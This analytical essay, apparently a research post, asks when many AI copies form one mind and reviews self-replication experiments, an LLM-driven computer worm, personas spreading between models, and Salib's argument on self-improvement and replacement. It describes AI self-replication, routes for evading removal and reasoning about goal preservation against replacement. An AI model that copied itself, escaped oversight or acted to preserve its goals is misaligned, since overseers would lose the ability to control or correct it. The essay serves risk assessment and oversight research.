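Shared weights are the easiest criterion to check, but they don't make copies act together. A buyer and a seller could use two copies of the same model to bargain against each other.

Shared memory is closer to what people mean by one mind, but it comes in degrees. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour. Fifty-nine minutes after synchronising, they have accumulated nearly a billion hours of separate experience. It would be odd to say that they become one system every hour and then gradually stop being one.

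A shared goal may not be enough to make copies count as one system. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related brain emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would have little trouble with disloyal members, but its members would still need contact to work as one system. The warehouse copies have the same goal from the start, and they catch nothing without contact.

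*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) argues that effective groups need both shared objectives and members who contribute different things. It uses information theory to measure synergy, which is roughly the information that members provide jointly but not separately. In the warehouse example, the Leeds and Hull records reveal the fraud only when combined. Splitting the database between two groups of 500 copies is a simple test of how much the copies depend on one another. If the manager chose the warehouses at random, each pair of false entries has about a 50% chance of ending up in the same half, so the two groups miss about half the fraud. The share they miss is a good measure of how much the connections matter, though a firm of human auditors would also do worse if split in two.

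Bandwidth seems more promising, because the parts of a brain exchange information much faster than two people can. Bostrom calculates that a brain can't be larger than about 0.11 cubic metres if signals must make a round trip between any two parts of it in under ten milliseconds. An electronic system with the same time limit could be about a thousand kilometres across, so copies in different cities could in principle be as closely connected as the two sides of a brain.

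How fast a group must be to count as one system depends on the task. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace observes that organisations are slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target, an employee can react as fast as anyone else, but the company did its thinking months earlier, when it wrote the procedures and hired the employee. Target might therefore count as one system when it plans a new shop but not when it catches a thief.

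Copies can also gain less from a connection than its raw bandwidth suggests. If a model has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. If the model has 80 layers, each with 8,192 numbers of 16 bits, it computes about ten million bits of internal state for each token. Sharing these states instead of the text takes about 600,000 times the bandwidth, but another copy could recompute them all from the full text.

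### Groups as agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a theory of when a group is itself an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises List's conditions for agency. An agent represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on its environment on the basis of both. A corporation is the standard example of a group agent, since it has accounts, plans and the power to sign contracts. The warehouse copies come fairly close to meeting the conditions once they have a database, a shared task and a way to send the auditor a joint report.

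The idea that groups can be agents has critics. Soon after the Second World War, Lewis argued that a sentence about what a company did is at best shorthand for what various people did, and that only those people are responsible. He was concerned with the dignity of the individual, so his objection matters more for assigning blame than for predicting what a group of AI copies can do.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on prediction that doesn't require looking inside the group. Under this test, a group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. In the simplest version, a rational agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in each situation. Any behaviour is rational for something that values every outcome equally, so a non-trivial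 agent must also behave differently in at least two situations.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a common design for learning systems with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict rewards accurately, and the actor chooses whatever the critic rates highest. Neither part tries to maximise the actual reward, but the system as a whole effectively does. They worry that several simple AI systems could form a "super-agent" with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone. They also measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into one agent, so on their account a group can be an agent to some degree.

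Agency is the best of these criteria for deciding whether an overseer should treat a group as one actor. It doesn't show whether the group has collective or quality intelligence, because a group can act as one agent without being intelligent. A committee, for example, can pursue the same goal for years and still think no better than its average member.

### Is there a boundary at all?

To avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence above the performance of large groups of human experts. They accept that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, and they compare it with the best that a large, well-coordinated human group could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of ideal size.

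This is sensible for a report about when AI will surpass human organisations. It is less useful for finding out how an AI did so, since a billion copies of a mediocre model and one brilliant model could both qualify. It also doesn't help classify systems that fall short.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence doubts that anyone can fully separate individual from collective intelligence, even in humans. In his view, people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another to plan together, and their societies then became more complex as they became more intelligent. He thinks Bostrom treats human intelligence as purely individual, but Lawrence expects algorithms built to imitate it to operate at the scale of a society.

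Bostrom's partial answer is that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the abilities that distinguish humans, while ants in large, orderly societies don't, so some of the difference must lie in individual brains. But he concedes in a note that even an isolated band may use a language and tools that a much larger population developed, and that it inherits the work of all its ancestors. His evidence therefore shows that individual brains matter, which Lawrence doesn't deny, but not how much a brain could do without what it learned from others.

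In *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, the biologists Watson and Levin (2023) argue that all individuals are collectives, because they are made of parts. They reject the common objection that an organism differs from a mere group because natural selection rewards its parts for working together. If they are right, joint training wouldn't create a sharp boundary between one AI and many either.

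Deciding where one system ends and another begins is probably harder for AI than for people. Genewein and colleagues report Lawrence's point that humans can process far more information than they can take in or pass on, while the difference is much smaller for machines. A person's thoughts mostly stay in one head, which gives us a natural place to draw the line. AI copies can share more of what they process, so the line depends much more on how somebody has connected them.

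Although the boundary is vague, there are clear cases on both sides. Bostrom accepts some vagueness in his definitions and trusts readers to interpret them sensibly. A single copy whose weights are spread over eleven chips is clearly one system, because no chip can produce a word without the others. MoltBook, a large society of AI agents, is clearly many systems. *Superminds Test* (2026) found that MoltBook's joint answers were far less accurate than those of individual frontier models working alone, and that most comments were superficial or irrelevant.

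Parallel reasoning falls between these cases and is already in use, so the vagueness can have practical consequences. Suppose a regulator required a safety review for every smarter system but not for extra copies of an approved one. A developer could avoid review by connecting the copies more and more closely while still calling them copies. The regulator could prevent this without deciding how many minds there were, by requiring a review whenever the weights, the number of copies or the connections between them changed by more than a stated amount.

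## Sorting concrete kinds of self-copying AI

What an AI system gains by copying itself depends on what spreads and how much contact the copies have with each other. The table applies Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence to five cases. Most of these systems are far from superintelligent, so the second column shows only the direction in which each gains.

| Case | Form gained | What limits it | Observation that would reveal it |
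|---|---|---|---|
| A model that copies itself unchanged | Collective, if the copies work together | Machines able to run the model | The number of copies grows, but each scores the same when tested alone |
| A self-spreading program run by a weak model | Collective, mostly through retries | Poorly protected machines | Later copies get through where earlier ones failed, but single attempts don't become more successful |
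| A persona or prompt that spreads across models | Collective, with speed and quality borrowed from the host model | Access to other people's models | The same text turns up on different models, and its ability changes with the model |
| Scattered copies with little contact | Barely collective | Communication | Cutting the remaining links hardly changes what the group achieves |
| A large fleet in one data centre that trains on its own experience | Collective and quality | Chips, and trustworthy tests of each new version | A disconnected copy beats last month's copy on the same budget |

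None of the five gains speed by copying, so any extra speed has to come from its host or owner.

### Models told to copy themselves

The best-known replication experiments come from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave two openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, control of a computer's command line and told them to replicate themselves on the same device. A supporting program passed the result of each command back to the model and prompted it to plan three steps ahead, and no human intervened. A trial succeeded only if a separate copy was running at the end and could keep going without the original.

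Qwen succeeded in nine of its ten trials and Llama in five, and neither ever refused. In three trials, Llama didn't work out what copying itself required, such as giving the copy its own running model. In another failed trial, a system shut down its own model because of a suspected conflict between two programs, which ended the run. With only ten trials each, the gap is weak evidence that Qwen is better at the task, since two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven by chance.

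In a follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the same group (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models, and 11 could copy themselves, this time onto a separate machine. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion, and only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, succeeded. So a model's quality affects how well it can copy itself, though copying doesn't improve that quality.

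The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* accepts that the systems in the 2024 study copied their weights and adapted to errors, but points out that this falls short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. The researchers provided the hardware, access and instruction. The trials mostly show that models can install an open model, which is routine work for programmers. They don't show that a model could pay for its own computers or keep running if someone tried to remove it.

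They also leave open whether a model would copy itself without being asked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test that gives agents ordinary jobs, such as balancing the load on a service, and checks whether they start copies of themselves to get the job done.

Newer models do much better. In May 2026, Palisade Research published a test of whether models could hack into a machine and set up a copy there. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate on the whole task rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's within 12 months.

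The most recent result comes from an October report from Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which Zhou and Freeman (2026) ask whether AI could spread across cheap household devices. In their main test, the open model GLM-5.2 had to set up a working model on each of eight simulated Android devices, on a network without internet access. It reached all eight in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect models with at most 30 billion weights to match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

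The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the objections. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. The simulated devices required no login, and Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success.

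Kurtzer is right about self-replication, at least in this test. The devices were too small for GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B on them, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The number of copies of Llama grew, but GLM-5.2, which was doing the thinking, never copied itself. If somebody had switched off the server, the eight copies of Llama would have had to carry on alone, and the other small models that Zhou and Freeman tested couldn't yet complete the whole cycle.

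### A weak model that keeps trying

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Ordinary worms rely on a fixed list of security flaws, so repairing those flaws stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to choose its approach to each machine. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. It spread to 20.4 machines on average, and its longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

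The model was small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Guan and colleagues think that such models already reason well enough for the job and mainly lack knowledge, which a surrounding program can supply. If so, the surrounding program made the first copy more capable than the model alone, before it had spread anywhere.

Numbers also helped because when one copy fails to break into a machine, other copies try again, each with a fresh line of reasoning, as Guan and colleagues explain in a passage Clark quotes in *Import AI 467*. This is a collective gain, because the group gets into machines that most of its members would fail to enter. But it is the same gain as coverage from repeated attempts, so a single copy could achieve it too, given more time. The copies' positions may matter more, since a copy on one machine can sometimes reach others that the first copy couldn't contact. This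 gives the group more access without requiring any copy to think better.

Clark estimates that a full attack succeeds about 37% of the time. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, two attempts per machine would reach 60% of the network and ten would reach 99%. The worm reached 62% in a week, so either most machines got very few attempts or some were far harder to infect than others.

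The success rate per attempt could help show whether the copies are learning or only retrying. The machines left after many attempts tend to be the hardest to break into, so if the copies learn nothing, the rate should fall over time. A steady or rising rate would suggest that the copies were passing on what they had found out.

Zhou and Freeman's experiments include an example of such learning. When a copy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B failed to get another model running on unfamiliar hardware, a new copy took over with the failed copy's notes and error logs. 华尔街见闻 reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations 61% to 84%, with no change to the weights. But if the later figures count tasks that earlier generations had already solved, retries alone could explain them. With a 45% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 70% in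 two independent attempts and 83% in three. A fair comparison would give the same number of new copies the same tasks without the notes.

Zhou and Freeman also let the small model query Claude Opus 4.8 for advice. This didn't help, because the small model couldn't identify useful questions. A weak system may therefore be unable to gain quality from a strong one, even when it is allowed to consult it.

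### A persona without weights of its own

A copy's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights, so a text file can carry an agent's goals, memories and manner from one model to another. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers agents that might spread this way. Current models would struggle to steal a model's weights, partly because the files are so large. A persona with its memories might take up 100 kilobytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 gigabytes, over a million times as much. The agent can also rent a commercial model instead of stealing one.

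If replication means starting further copies of the same model, a persona that moves between models doesn't replicate. In the formula p(y | c, θ), the persona spreads by copying the context c, and it runs on whatever weights θ are available. Its quality and speed therefore depend on the model it runs on. When a company releases a better model, every persona with access to it becomes smarter without doing anything.

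Someone who followed one persona for a year could easily mistake this for self-improvement. To tell the two apart, an evaluator could run last year's text on this year's model, and this year's text on last year's model. If only changing the model makes a difference, the persona hasn't improved.

Its text may well improve, though. One reader quoted in *Personality Self-Replicators* commented that agents will commonly work out what would help them operate better and then deploy a copy of themselves with those changes. Versions that spread well would become more common, much as chain letters did, but they might not be good at anything else. Another reader quoted there thinks most self-replicating agents will be ones that people are happy to have around and trade with.

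A persona needs somewhere to run, so model owners have some control over it. A company that recognises a harmful persona can block its accounts, which would stop thousands of copies at once if they all used that company's model. The post describes Moltbunker, an advertised project to host agents beyond any person's direct control, as a likely cryptocurrency scam. A working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year, according to the post.

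### Copies in living rooms and copies in a data centre

Zhou and Freeman also ran a model with 26 billion weights on 15 cheap Android TV boxes. Each box held a slice of the model, so the 15 boxes made up one copy, like a model spread over several chips. They produced 0.39 tokens per second, about a twentieth of the speed of human thought. At that rate, a 500-token plan would take 21 minutes.

Suppose such copies spread through thousands of homes and seldom communicated. Each could look for a way to earn money, and some would succeed, but they couldn't easily tell the rest or send them part of a larger job. The group would be large, and it would be hard to remove because it would have no central machine to switch off, as Zhou and Freeman point out. It would hardly count as a collective intelligence, though, because its members would achieve so little together. The copies would also share every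 weakness in their weights, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all.

The longer the copies stayed apart, the more they would differ, because each would build up its own notes. These differences could make them more useful to one another if somebody reconnected them, but could also leave them with incompatible plans.

By contrast, a fleet of copies in one data centre is easy to find and switch off, but fast links let the copies pool their work, and their owner can train the next version on that work. This is the only one of the five cases in which copying regularly leads to a more able model.

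AI companies already have parts of such a fleet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents, and reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Huamani reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (September 2026) that Claude handles 26% of the company's research and development on models. Neither figure measures how much better the next model becomes. People still decide what to train and when, so the owner copies and improves the fleet with the fleet's help.

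### Would an AI have reason to copy itself but not improve itself?

Many writers on AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such an AI would usually have good reason not to. He takes the standard argument that a highly capable AI threatens people if its goals differ from theirs, and applies it to an AI deciding whether to build a more capable one.

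His example is an AI whose training rewarded it for making paper clips. It learned to pursue bending metal, because that was how it had earned its rewards. Now it trains a successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and learns to pursue casting. The successor does better by the measure used in training, but it is a disaster for the original, because a stronger system now pursues a different use for the same metal.

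The original can't prevent this by handing over its own goal directly. The rewards are written in code that it can copy, but its real goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. It faces the same alignment problem as its makers, so it would do better to wait until it has solved that problem.

The prediction depends on the order in which AI systems become able to see this danger, improve themselves, and align what they build. Salib thinks they will probably gain these abilities in that order, since most people can grasp the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while around human ability if AIs get to decide. He adds that AIs might resist an arms race better than people can, for example by showing one another their code.

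Salib thinks copying may not avoid the problem, even though it involves no new training that could change the AI's goal. Large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. And if an AI's goal refers to itself, such as bending as much metal as it can, an exact copy would aim to bend the metal itself and so become a rival. He expects such goals to be the default, because training has to reward an AI for what it does itself. An AI that received a reward whenever anyone made a paper clip would learn very little.

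This seems weaker than the rest of his argument. Language models are often asked for a result, such as a program that passes its tests, and a copy that produced it would satisfy the request equally well. Even when copies are rivals, each is no more capable than the original. A thousand hostile copies could overpower the original, but it can decide how many to start.

If copying mostly escapes Salib's argument, an AI that followed his reasoning would copy itself but not improve itself, and its gains would be collective. The argument would apply again once the copies trained on what they had learned, because every round of training can change their goals. Sharing notes would be less risky but not entirely safe, since notes also influence what a copy does.

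Salib's main conclusion is also open to objection, because refusing to improve isn't safe for an AI that people plan to replace anyway. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of achieving its goal if it stays as it is. A successor would have a 90% chance of achieving whatever goal it had, but only a 30% chance of having the same goal. Building the successor gives the original goal a 27% chance, so a rational AI would build it. Salib's argument is much stronger for an AI that is already secure.

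Current models also help build their successors when developers ask them to. Salib could answer that he is writing about agents that act on their own goals, and he explicitly sets aside tools that have no grasp of their goals. But he also reports that GPT-4 could explain why an AI might have reason to worry about a more capable one, so being able to explain the danger evidently isn't enough to make a model refuse the work. Perhaps today's models don't have lasting goals that a successor could threaten. In that case, his argument applies to a kind of AI that may come later, and how reassuring it is depends on whether developers build that kind.

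### What an overseer would have to measure

The three forms are useful to a risk assessor mainly because they call for different measurements. Counting copies and measuring computing power shows how large a population could be, and testing one copy shows how capable it is. Neither shows whether the copies are learning from one another. Suppose two populations each have 10,000 copies of the same model, and one exchanges notes and retrains every week while the other does neither. Both would get identical results on the first day, but a month later the population that shares notes and retrains might be far more dangerous.

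An overseer would have to repeat the ability test over time on a copy taken from the population, along with its notes. Testing the same copy without the notes would show how much of any improvement was in the weights. Someone who tested only the original model, however carefully, would miss the notes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment.

Even a count of the copies can mislead. A past network of hijacked devices, many of them TV boxes, had more than two million machines at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports Zhou and Freeman's calculation that this many boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model, but that their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100 chips, which would fit on a few shelves in a data centre. Because the copies would be slow but extremely hard to remove, a regulator who looked only at their number or only at their computing power would misjudge the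 network.

A simpler description calls a superintelligence "wide" if it consists of many systems and "tall" if each one is very able. The terms are easy to remember and make it natural to describe a data-centre fleet as growing in both directions. Bostrom's forms can also combine, but they sound more like mutually exclusive categories. However, width and height leave out speed, and like Bostrom's forms they describe a system at one moment, so they don't show how fast it is learning.

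An evaluator could also drop the labels and record the number of copies, the speed of each, its ability on a fixed set of tests, and how fast that ability is rising. For the TV boxes, the first two entries would be 133,000 copies and 0.39 tokens per second, which gives a total of about 52,000 tokens per second. A fleet of 10,000 copies of the same model at 50 tokens per second would have fewer than a tenth as many copies but produce nearly ten times as many tokens per second.

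This record is more informative than any of the labels, and it avoids arguments about whether a linked group is one mind. It needs a fifth entry for how closely the copies are connected, because that affects which jobs they can share. The ability entry must list results by task, since a model can improve at one task while getting worse at another. A company could fill in the whole record for its own fleet. If copies had escaped, an investigator might have a sample of the weights and some network traffic. That would be enough to test one copy's ability and estimate its speed, but the investigator would have to guess how many copies there were and what they had learned since the sample was taken.
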